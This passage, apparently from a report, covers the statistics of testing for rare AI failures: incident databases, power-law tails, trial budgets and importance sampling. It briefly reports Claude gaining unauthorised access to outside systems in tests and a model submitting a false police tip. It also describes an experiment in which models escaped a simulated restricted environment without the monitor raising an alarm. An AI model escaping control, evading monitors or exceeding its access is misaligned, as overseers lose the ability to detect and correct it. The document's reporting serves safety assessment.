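The measured rates cannot show whether failures follow a power law, because there are only 20 of them and each of OpenAI's categories, like the labels for disengagements, may include several failure modes. The rates range from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, a factor of about 150, and the four most common kinds of misbehaviour account for 72% of the total. The lowest rates also depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 responses, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for extremism. The same mistakes would appear in both the forecast and the outcome, making the forecast look more accurate than it was.

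Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Assuming that their search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. A kind just below that limit would still occur some 29,000 times in a billion responses. The simulation will also usually miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Nobody has yet compared forecasts from the extreme-value method with misbehaviour rates in real traffic, where the method would be most useful.

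A developer can also search its records for rare events, but the rate it gets depends on which records it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one per 120 million. An earlier search had found three of the four among 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, or one per 47,000. All four happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The higher rate is more relevant to a model doing cybersecurity work, and neither rate applies to ordinary users.

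Counting failures in real traffic also becomes harder if models learn to hide them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time in the least protected environment, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reported. That is about 16% of all runs, and a developer who relied on the monitor's alarms would have counted none of them.

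## AI incident databases: how harm is distributed

OpenAI can count misbehaviour in its own traffic, but the harm AI does elsewhere mostly becomes known through news reports. Several public databases collect these reports and group them into incidents. They cover far more kinds of AI system than road tests or jailbreak experiments do, so they are an obvious place to look for a heavy tail of harm.

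### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers submit articles and editors group them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news platform. It separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent source.

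| Database | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,498 incidents (10 June) |
| RiskNet | 54,386 incidents |

RiskNet has 37 times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, largely because it searches more news. Two-thirds of RiskNet's reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI.

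An incident can occur without any failure of the AI, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program that works as designed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 567 of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT data (38%) come under malicious actors and only 314 (21%) under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

The number of incidents also depends on how a database groups articles. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same event can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 records. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

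### RiskNet's power law

For RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues identified 777,100 reports about AI risks and kept the 264,776 that described a specific event. About 30% of the resulting incidents have a single report, and the average incident has 4.87. They fitted a power law to the tail, with an exponent of about 2.53. They don't state where the tail begins or how they fitted the power law, and they didn't test a log-normal or any other alternative.

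The paper also doesn't state whether 2.53 is the exponent of the density or the slope of the cumulative curve, on which the fit is drawn. If it is the exponent of the density, the chance that an incident has more than x reports falls as x^−1.53. If it is the slope of the cumulative curve, the chance falls as x^−2.53. The first reading follows the usual convention and agrees better with the paper's other figures. About 3.5% of incidents have more than 20 reports, and if the report counts of these incidents followed the steeper curve, the standard deviation over all incidents would be smaller than the reported 8.99.

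Under either reading, the tail stops too soon for a pure power law. If the line continued without limit from 20 reports upwards, RiskNet would have about 90 incidents with more than 151 reports, or about 12 under the steeper reading, but it has none.

The matching method is a likely cause. For each report, the program considered only the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details. It then grouped reports only if every one matched every other. One report plus 150 partners makes 151, exactly the size of the largest incident. (The two lists can contain up to 300 different reports between them, so 151 is not a strict limit.)

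The grouping rule has an even larger effect. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues put two reports in the same incident if both matched a third, and more than 260,000 reports merged into one incident. The stricter rule produced too many incidents, splitting a test set with 351 known incidents into 476.

Even with perfect grouping, the counts would measure only how much attention each incident received. California's mandatory crash reports can be used to check how closely attention follows events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly counts. When Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the database showed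 a slight, statistically insignificant rise over the following six months.

### Severity ratings

Abraham and colleagues also examined the severity of 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were negligible or minor.

These ratings measure impact on national security, so a low rating does not mean that little physical harm occurred. A Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018 each killed someone, yet neither is rated severe. Of the three incidents rated substantial, only one was a crash, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The others concerned the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Police injury classes, such as those used in Waymo's crash figures, are a far better guide to physical harm.

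Even a better scale would not yield the harm tail index b if it only ranked harms, because calculating b requires knowing how many times worse one level is than another. In the self-driving data, 42 incidents were rated at least minor and three at least substantial, a 14-fold drop. If the threshold for substantial harm is 10 times the threshold for minor harm, b is 1.15. If it is 100 times as high, b is 0.57. The ratings fit both values equally well, but under an unlimited power law the average harm is finite when b is 1.15 and infinite when b is 0.57.

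Assigning numbers to the categories only hides this problem. Abraham and colleagues gave negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3 and substantial ones 10, so the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the total harm. If substantial incidents had a weight of 100 instead, they would account for 67%.

The MIT ratings are more detailed, with scores from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm in each incident, and separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Giudici and colleagues used these to calculate Gini indices, which are best known as measures of income inequality. They had no measurements of the harm itself, so they applied the index to the number of incidents at each rating from 1 to 5. A Gini index of the harm done by each incident would instead show how much of the total came from the worst cases.

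Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater severity. Environmental harm has the highest of their main indices, at 0.461, because nearly all incidents have the same low environmental rating. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Malicious content has the lowest index because its ratings are more varied, although its direct ratings lean furthest towards the severe end.

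The top category also has no upper limit. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. Those ten could all be losses of similar size, or one could exceed the other nine combined. The rating removes this difference, which is where a heavy tail would show up.

Research on data breaches can go further because a breach has a measurable size, such as the number of records exposed. Researchers have published both power-law and log-normal fits to breach sizes, but more data can help decide between them. Similarly, Henderson and colleagues could estimate b for cyber losses because they had a victim count for each event.

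The MIT data include fields for the number of people involved in each incident, which might serve the same purpose if they were complete and accurate. But Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that contributors to the AI Incident Database fill in its optional classifications inconsistently and that most reports contain only the basic details.

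### From incident counts to failure rates

The databases can't provide failure rates because they don't record trials. Mengesha and colleagues estimated both failures and trials for US conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
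| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of records rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half, because chatbot use grew faster than failures. Someone who saw only the database would wrongly conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The harmful shares are probably too high, since OpenAI measured its rates of bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations. But even if the true number of harmful conversations in 2025 were a hundred times smaller, there would be only one record for every 3,300 of them. The 12 records also don't correspond to 12 conversations, since six describe individual people, three describe safety tests and three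 are broader accounts, one of which draws on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

A count of trials helps only if it covers the same systems as the incidents. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 self-driving incidents by 23.4 million test miles in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some of the incidents happened outside California, and the calculation leaves out the miles driven there. For deepfakes, they had no direct measure of use, so they substituted the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

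Selective reporting makes the incidents in a database unrepresentative. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 90% of one kind of incident pass each stage, 53% reach the database. If only 50% of another kind pass each stage, 1.6% reach it. The first kind would then look 34 times as common as the second even if both happened equally often. Dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is likely to be included, while harm from a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages certain neighbourhoods may never appear.

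This selection can also make the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose the chance that harm exceeds x falls as x^−1.5, but worse incidents attract more attention, so the chance of being recorded rises as x^0.5. Among recorded incidents, the chance of exceeding x then falls only as x^−1. The distortion stops at the level of harm where every incident gets recorded, but nobody knows what that level is for AI.

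Incidents can also take a long time to reach a database. For self-driving incidents, the average delay was 170 days. The log-normal that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so most reports arrive fairly soon but a few take years. Recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how easily a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved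 murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The spam label kept the tip from misleading detectives, but it also made the failure harder to discover. If Anthropic had not disclosed the incident, it would probably have failed at the first stage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action and says the cases the company had found had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for further cases.

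A database can record the Philadelphia tip as one incident. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many web pages Claude had worked on in such tests and how many other false submissions went unread in a spam folder.

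## How heavy tails change the number of trials needed

The zero-failure rule doesn't depend on how a system's failures are distributed. Suppose a system has m failure modes with rates λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ that strike independently, and the trials are independent draws from real use. One trial passes with probability

1 − p = (1−λ₁)(1−λ₂)…(1−λₘ),

and n trials all pass with probability (1−p)^n.

The separate rates affect the result only through p, so about 3/p trials without a failure bound the total failure rate at p whether it comes from one failure mode or a million. (If some modes tend to strike together, the first line changes, but p is still the chance that a trial fails in any way, and the second line still holds.)

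A heavy tail also increases the testing needed for assurance by slowing the repairs that make a system good enough to pass and by making the average harm hard to measure. Clustered failures and very large numbers of users increase the testing needed whether or not the tail is heavy.

### The cost of finding and fixing

As with the mainframe faults, a failure mode with rate λ contributes λe^(−λn) on average to the failure rate after n trials of find-and-fix testing. The expected residual failure rate is therefore

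R(n) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢn).

With a power-law density of cλ^−(1+a), the sum becomes an integral. Substituting u = λn moves n outside it:

R(n) = c ∫ λ^(−a) e^(−λn) dλ = c Γ(1−a) · n^−(1−a).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(1−a) doesn't depend on n. The formula applies once testing has run long enough to find the most common failure modes. Setting a to 0 gives the k/t decline seen in mainframe software. Ben-Hamou and colleagues quote a theorem by Karlin that gives essentially the same decline when the rates only approximately follow a power law.

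To divide the residual failure rate by F, a tester must multiply the total number of trials by F^(1/(1−a)).

| Rate exponent a | Multiple of trials for a tenfold reduction | For a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

A tenfold reduction would take about 25 times as many trials at the exponent estimated from fuzzing jpegtran (a = 0.28), and about 67 times as many at the one for ffmpeg (a = 0.45). Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that at the limit, a = 1, almost every mode in the record has occurred only once. Nearly every failure then comes from a new mode, so fixing the modes already recorded hardly helps.

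If a thousand failure modes each occur once in a million trials, the residual failure rate after n trials is 0.001 · e^(−n/1,000,000), so each tenfold reduction takes another 2.3 million trials. Under a power law, each tenfold reduction requires multiplying the number of trials instead of adding a fixed number.

A log-normal distribution of rates lies between these cases. The integral has no exact formula, as Bishop and Bloomfield note, but it can be calculated numerically. If the natural logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 3, which is typical of the IBM products, then once testing has removed 90% of the original failure rate, the next tenfold reduction takes about 27 times as many trials, the one after that 11 times as many and the third 7 times as many.

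### Mistaking the shape of the tail

The first of those log-normal steps, from 10% of the original failure rate to 1%, looks just like a power law with a = 0.3. A tester who fitted that power law and wanted another hundredfold reduction would budget for more than 700 times as many trials, when about 80 times would be enough.

Budgeting for a log-normal when the rates follow a power law is more dangerous than the reverse. If a = 0.3, running 80 times as many trials will reduce the failure rate only about 21-fold, and the system will go into service with nearly five times the planned failure rate.

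Even a tester who is right about the power law needs an accurate exponent. Under a perfect power law with a = 0.5, a record of about 60 distinct failure modes would determine a to within roughly 0.1 either way, with 95% confidence. That leaves a wide range of budgets for a hundredfold reduction:

- If a is 0.4, it takes 2,200 times as many trials.
- If a is 0.5, it takes 10,000 times as many.
- If a is 0.6, it takes 100,000 times as many.

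The range widens as a approaches 1, because the exponent is 1/(1−a). A tenfold reduction takes 100,000 times as many trials when a is 0.8, and 10 billion times as many when a is 0.9.

The log-normal is also sensitive to errors in its parameters. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that a 10% error in a standard deviation of 3 shifts the peak of the distribution by a factor of two. They advise testers who are unsure of the parameters to use a worst-case bound instead of the fitted curve.

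The mainframe data suggest that early forecasts may be too pessimistic. Brady and colleagues interpret those data as having an exponent near 0.5 among the common faults and near 0 among the rare ones. A tester who measured only the common faults would expect each tenfold reduction in the failure rate to require 100 times as many trials, but that multiple would fall towards 10 as testing reached the rarer faults. Other kinds of system may not share this pattern.

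### Heavy-tailed harm

Counting failures treats a scraped bumper and a fatal crash alike. An insurer or regulator may want the average harm instead, which is much harder to estimate when harm is heavy-tailed.

When the harm has a finite variance, the error of an average over n failures shrinks as n^(−1/2), so ten times the precision takes 100 times as many failures. If the harm tail index b is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The error then shrinks only as

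n^−(1−1/b).

Heavy tails increase the number of failures needed to estimate average harm because the average depends so much on the single worst case. Among n failures with tail exponent b, the worst does about n^(1/b) times as much harm as the smallest. Dividing that multiple by n gives the amount it adds to the average, in units of the smallest harm. With b = 1.5, the worst of 1,000 failures is about 100 times the minimum and adds 0.1 to an average of 3. The worst of a million is about 10,000 times the minimum and adds 0.01. An unusually severe or mild worst case can shift the average by about that much, so an estimate ten times as precise takes 1,000 times as many failures. With b = 1.2, it takes a million times as many.

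Better statistics can't remove this cost. When researchers know only that a moment of order α is bounded, for α between 1 and 2, no method can make the error shrink faster than n^−(1−1/α), as van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, explain. (The moment of order α is the average of the harm raised to the power α. Under a power law, it is finite for every α below b.)

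Some methods make very large errors less likely. The *median of means* splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one catastrophe can distort only one block's average. Its guarantee requires about 2.3 times as much data to cut the chance of a given error from 5% to 0.1%. With an ordinary average and b = 1.5, the same improvement can take around 2,500 times as much. But tenfold precision still requires 1,000 times as much data with either method.

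Taleb (2018) gives a more extreme example in *How Much Data Do You Need?*: the "80/20" distribution popularly associated with wealth, which has a tail index of about 1.14. He says it requires more than a billion times as many observations as bell-shaped data, but the multiple depends on the precision required. By the formula above, it takes about 34,000 times as many observations to match the precision of 30 bell-shaped ones, and 1.6 billion times as many to match the precision of 1,000.

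These figures are counts of failures, so the number of trials needed is larger. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a tester needs about a million trials to see 1,000 failures.

If b is 1 or less, as it may be for cyber losses, the average is infinite unless something limits the harm. A real loss can't exceed the wealth of the world, but the average then depends on the limit. With b = 0.8, the average is about 75 times the smallest loss if the limit is a million times the smallest loss, and about 310 times if the limit is a billion times.

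Past losses can't settle the matter because they include few or none of the very large losses that contribute most to the average. In a sample of 1,000 such losses, the largest would typically be about 5,600 times the smallest. With the lower of the two limits, about two-thirds of the average comes from the part of losses above that level.

A log-normal distribution of harm always has a finite variance, but its average may still take many failures to measure. Measuring the average to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 400 failures if harm is exponentially distributed. If harm is log-normal, it takes about 20,000 when the natural logarithm of harm has a standard deviation of 2, and about 3 million when the standard deviation is 3. Taleb concludes that the choice between a log-normal and a power law has little practical importance when the spread is large. That is reasonable for deciding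 how far to trust an average of past losses, but not for forecasting losses far larger than any in the data, where the two distributions give very different probabilities.

A tester can avoid the problem by estimating only the chance that a trial does more than, say, $1 million of damage. This is an ordinary failure rate, so 3/p trials without such a loss put it below p, however heavy the tail. But the result doesn't show how far above $1 million a loss could go.

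### Trials that fail together

So far the trials have been independent. Real tests often come in clusters, such as 1,000 junctions that a car crosses on the same rainy evening, or 1,000 questions put to a chatbot while one of its tools is broken. If each cluster has m trials and the correlation between failures in the same cluster is ρ, the number of trials needed rises by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

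When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second trial in a cluster fails given that the first one did. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 10.99, so a failed trial comes with about ten other failures on average. If failures always come in bursts of 11, there are one-eleventh as many bursts as failures, and a test has to run 11 times longer than if failures were independent to have the same chance of seeing any. Bounding the failure rate below one in a million then takes 33 million trials instead of three million.

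Even a correlation of 0.01 limits how much a tester can learn from one cluster. The table shows how many independent trials a cluster is equivalent to at that correlation.

| Trials in the cluster | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |

A cluster of any size gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent trials, which is 100 here, so a tester who can choose should use many small clusters. With clusters of ten, 3.3 million trials give as much information as the 33 million above, although setting up 327,000 clusters may cost more than running the extra trials. If ρ is 1, as when the 2025 power cut stranded many of Waymo's cars at once, the whole cluster counts as a single trial.

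A test without failures can't reveal the correlation ρ, because there are no failures to compare. The tester has to estimate ρ from failures seen earlier, during find-and-fix testing, and hope the remaining ones cluster in the same way.

### A billion uses

For a product with a billion uses, a failure rate below one in a billion means less than one expected failure. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion trials without a failure. In general, the test needs three times as many trials as the number of uses it covers.

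Even then, a failure rate just below one in a billion gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion uses. For that chance to fall to 5%, the failure rate must be about one in 20 billion, and demonstrating this takes nearly 60 billion trials.

A shorter test gives little reassurance about a much longer period of use. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, cite a result for a tester who initially considers all failure rates equally likely. After T trials without a failure, the chance of passing another t is

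T/(T + t).

A system that has passed three million trials has a 50% chance of passing the next three million, but only a 0.3% chance of passing a billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the reliability required of software such as flight controls. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the zero-failure rule requires three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

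Their main example was ten times stricter, allowing a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. The table shows how long a tester would expect to wait for that failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
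| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli added that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allowed tests of more than ten copies.

They also checked whether find-and-fix testing, combined with a reliability growth model, could shorten the wait. They used the six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had repeatedly debugged and assumed that the log-linear pattern, in which each repair divides the failure rate by a constant factor, would continue indefinitely. In one program that factor was about four, so 23 repairs would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take an average of 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. That is 2 to 25 times faster than waiting for the first failure of a finished system, but still far too slow to be practical. These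 estimates also depend on a pattern seen at failure rates above one in 100,000 holding down to a few in a million billion.

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound gives a similar answer without that assumption. A program that starts with N faults may need up to N/e billion hours of testing and repair before its expected failure rate falls to one per billion hours. With 100 faults, that is 37 billion hours.

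Three billion trials are much more practical for software that doesn't have to run in real time. A fuzzer that tries a thousand inputs a second would finish them in 35 days on one machine. A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, and three billion queries at one cent each would cost $30 million.

Judging the results can cost more than producing them. A person who spent one minute on each of three billion responses would need 25,000 years of full-time work. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling enough camera images to show directly that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver's. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion images at about €0.78 each, or €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would be far cheaper, but its errors would have to be rarer than the failures it was meant to detect.

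### A worked budget

Suppose a company sells an AI system that fills in customs forms. Each trial costs one cent, including an automatic check, and each repair costs $1,000. The company has run 100,000 trials and fixed every failure mode it saw. Ten of these modes had occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the remaining failure rate is 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000. A customer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one form in 100,000 is wrong.

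The shortest demonstration requires 300,000 trials without a failure and costs only $3,000. But at its present failure rate the system would produce about 30 failures in that many trials, so it would almost certainly fail the test. The system would need a failure rate of one in a million, a hundredfold improvement, to have a 74% chance of passing.

The company could instead plan from the start for a longer test that allows some failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after ten failures in n trials is 16.96/n, so a system with at most ten failures in 1.7 million trials meets the customer's limit. This test costs $17,000. A system with a failure rate of one in 200,000 has a 76% chance of passing, and reaching that rate takes only a 20-fold improvement.

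The table shows the total further cost of each plan if every repair works. This total includes the find-and-fix trials, the repairs and the demonstration.

| Rate exponent a | Short demonstration, no failures allowed | Long demonstration, up to ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $148,000 | $66,000 |
| 0.3 | $930,000 | $175,000 |
| 0.5 | $12 million | $800,000 |

With a = 0.5, the short demonstration requires a billion find-and-fix trials and about 2,000 repairs, compared with 40 million trials and 380 repairs for the long one. The heavier the tail of rare failure modes, the greater the advantage of stopping repairs early and demonstrating for longer. Both plans give the customer the same 95% assurance, but the system is probably five times less reliable under the plan with the longer demonstration.

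The company also has to decide what to do if a failure occurs during the short demonstration. Suppose one form goes wrong within the first 100,000 trials. By the usual bound for one failure, the company would now need 474,000 trials in total, so another 374,000 without a failure. (Extending the test in this way weakens the 95% guarantee.)

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats testing as a sequence of decisions. It represents the tester's belief about the failure rate as a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers. The tester adds each observed failure to one number and each trial to the other, then decides whether more testing is worthwhile. Someone who began by considering all failure rates equally likely would now put the chance that the next 374,000 trials all pass at only 4%. The chance would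 be 69% for someone certain that the failure rate had reached one in a million. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much the company trusts its earlier estimate.

Failures during tests on public roads do harm, so Morton and colleagues give the manufacturer a reward for reaching the confidence required for approval and a penalty for every hazardous event. In the simplest version, which looks only one step ahead, the manufacturer should never schedule a test whose expected penalty exceeds the reward. If the reward equals the penalty for five events and the record so far shows one event per 100,000 miles, the next test should not exceed 500,000 miles.

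### Starting again after a change

If the company changes the software, even to repair the fault that spoiled its demonstration, the new version has no failure-free trials of its own.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued against proving safety by mileage. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. That means one fatal accident per billion hours, or one per 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. They took 30 billion miles as the minimum for a test, but a car that just missed the target would have about a 37% chance of completing that distance without a fatal accident. Reaching 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles without one. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need more than 400 years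 to drive that far.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that testing must start again if a developer then changes a single line of the planning software, which decides how the car moves. The change might have introduced a new failure that the earlier miles can't rule out.

Recorded data can help test some changes. Other drivers react to what the car does, so a recording made with the old planner doesn't show how they would have reacted to the new one. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think engineers can test the car's sensing on recordings, because its decisions have less effect on what the cameras see. Similarly, a developer can test a new chatbot model on old questions, but in a long conversation the user's later messages depend on the old model's answers.

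A simulator can supply human drivers' reactions, but only those its designers have included. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts an existing planner's accident rate almost perfectly. A new planner then has a one in 100 million chance of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old planner never did this, so the simulator could have passed every earlier check without modelling the drivers' confusion. Its accuracy is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to new software. The example doesn't establish how often the accuracy fails to carry over, but developers could measure that for failures common enough to observe.

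Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and were proposing their own mathematical safety rules as an alternative to mileage. Their conclusion is correct if the tester assumes nothing about the change, but most engineers would make some assumptions, for example that a new warning light does not affect the brakes.

Brady and colleagues provide a way to calculate an intermediate case. If component j has been through tⱼ tests and the program uses it once every nⱼ trials, the program's failure rate is about

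E = Σ kⱼ/(tⱼnⱼ),

where each kⱼ is the constant in that component's k/t decline. Take a program with ten components that it uses in every trial, each with k = 1 and ten million tests behind it. Its failure rate is one in a million. If engineers replace one component with new code that has had 100,000 tests, the failure rate rises to 10.9 in a million. A change to a tenth of the program has made it 11 times less reliable, and the new component needs about ten million tests of its own to undo the damage. The other nine keep their records, provided that the new code doesn't change how the program uses them.

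Frequent updates limit what a company can demonstrate about the version in use. If it releases a new version every week and can check ten million trials in that time, it cannot show a failure rate below about three in ten million without making assumptions about what each update changed. Ten years without a failure would not lower that limit for the latest version.

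## Ways to bound risk with fewer trials

A company that can't run billions of trials can instead use knowledge of where failures are likely, rely on evidence gathered before the test, release the system slowly, or reduce the harm a failure can do. Each option depends on an assumption, and a heavy tail of rare failure modes weakens some of these assumptions more than others.

### Simulating dangerous moments more often

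Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models, also works for simulated driving. Suppose a lead car brakes hard at close range in one of every 10,000 encounters. The automated car behind it crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others, so its crash rate is one in a million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within 20%.

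The tester can instead make the lead car brake hard in half of the simulated encounters. That is 5,000 times as often as in real traffic, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. About 100 crashes will occur in 20,000 encounters, and the estimated rate is

(100 × 1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

The precision is the same with 5,000 times fewer encounters.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, explains the method with a similar braking example in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the underlying experiments. The researchers calculated which combinations of distance and speed should be safe for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. A statistical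 model learned where crashes began, and the simulator sampled that region more often. The gap between their upper bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of simulated runs, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its size therefore took about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred.

Dietrich and colleagues still draw a share of the runs from ordinary conditions, in case the model has missed a dangerous region. If half of the runs are ordinary, their formula can't give a 95% bound below about 17/N after N runs, even when none fail. Bounding a failure rate below one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs, whereas the zero-failure rule requires three million. The method saves the most runs when a tester wants to measure failures in a known region, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to rule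 out failures elsewhere.

Long scenes in busy traffic are harder to simulate this way because the weights multiply. Suppose the simulator raises the probability of a risky choice from 10% to 20% at each of 20 moments. A run in which drivers take every risk then counts as about a millionth of a run, and a run in which they take none counts as more than ten runs, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient, so many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) changed the traffic only at selected moments. They trained the surrounding vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. They report that this took far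 fewer than the hundreds of millions of test miles otherwise needed, without biasing the result.

The tester also has to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) took these frequencies from recordings of human drivers, then searched automatically for the best way to make lane changes riskier. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selected test cases directly from such recordings, aiming for a representative set that still covered high-risk cases.

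In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tried accelerated testing on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and found several previously unknown unsafe situations. But ordinary driving could measure a rate that high to within 20% in about 32,000 miles, so the result is weak evidence that accelerated testing is accurate for a car that crashes as rarely as people do.

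The system also lacked eight of the 14 basic driving skills tested. Part I of the study cites research in which more than 90% of self-driving crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, tests that focus on unusual situations could miss much of the risk.

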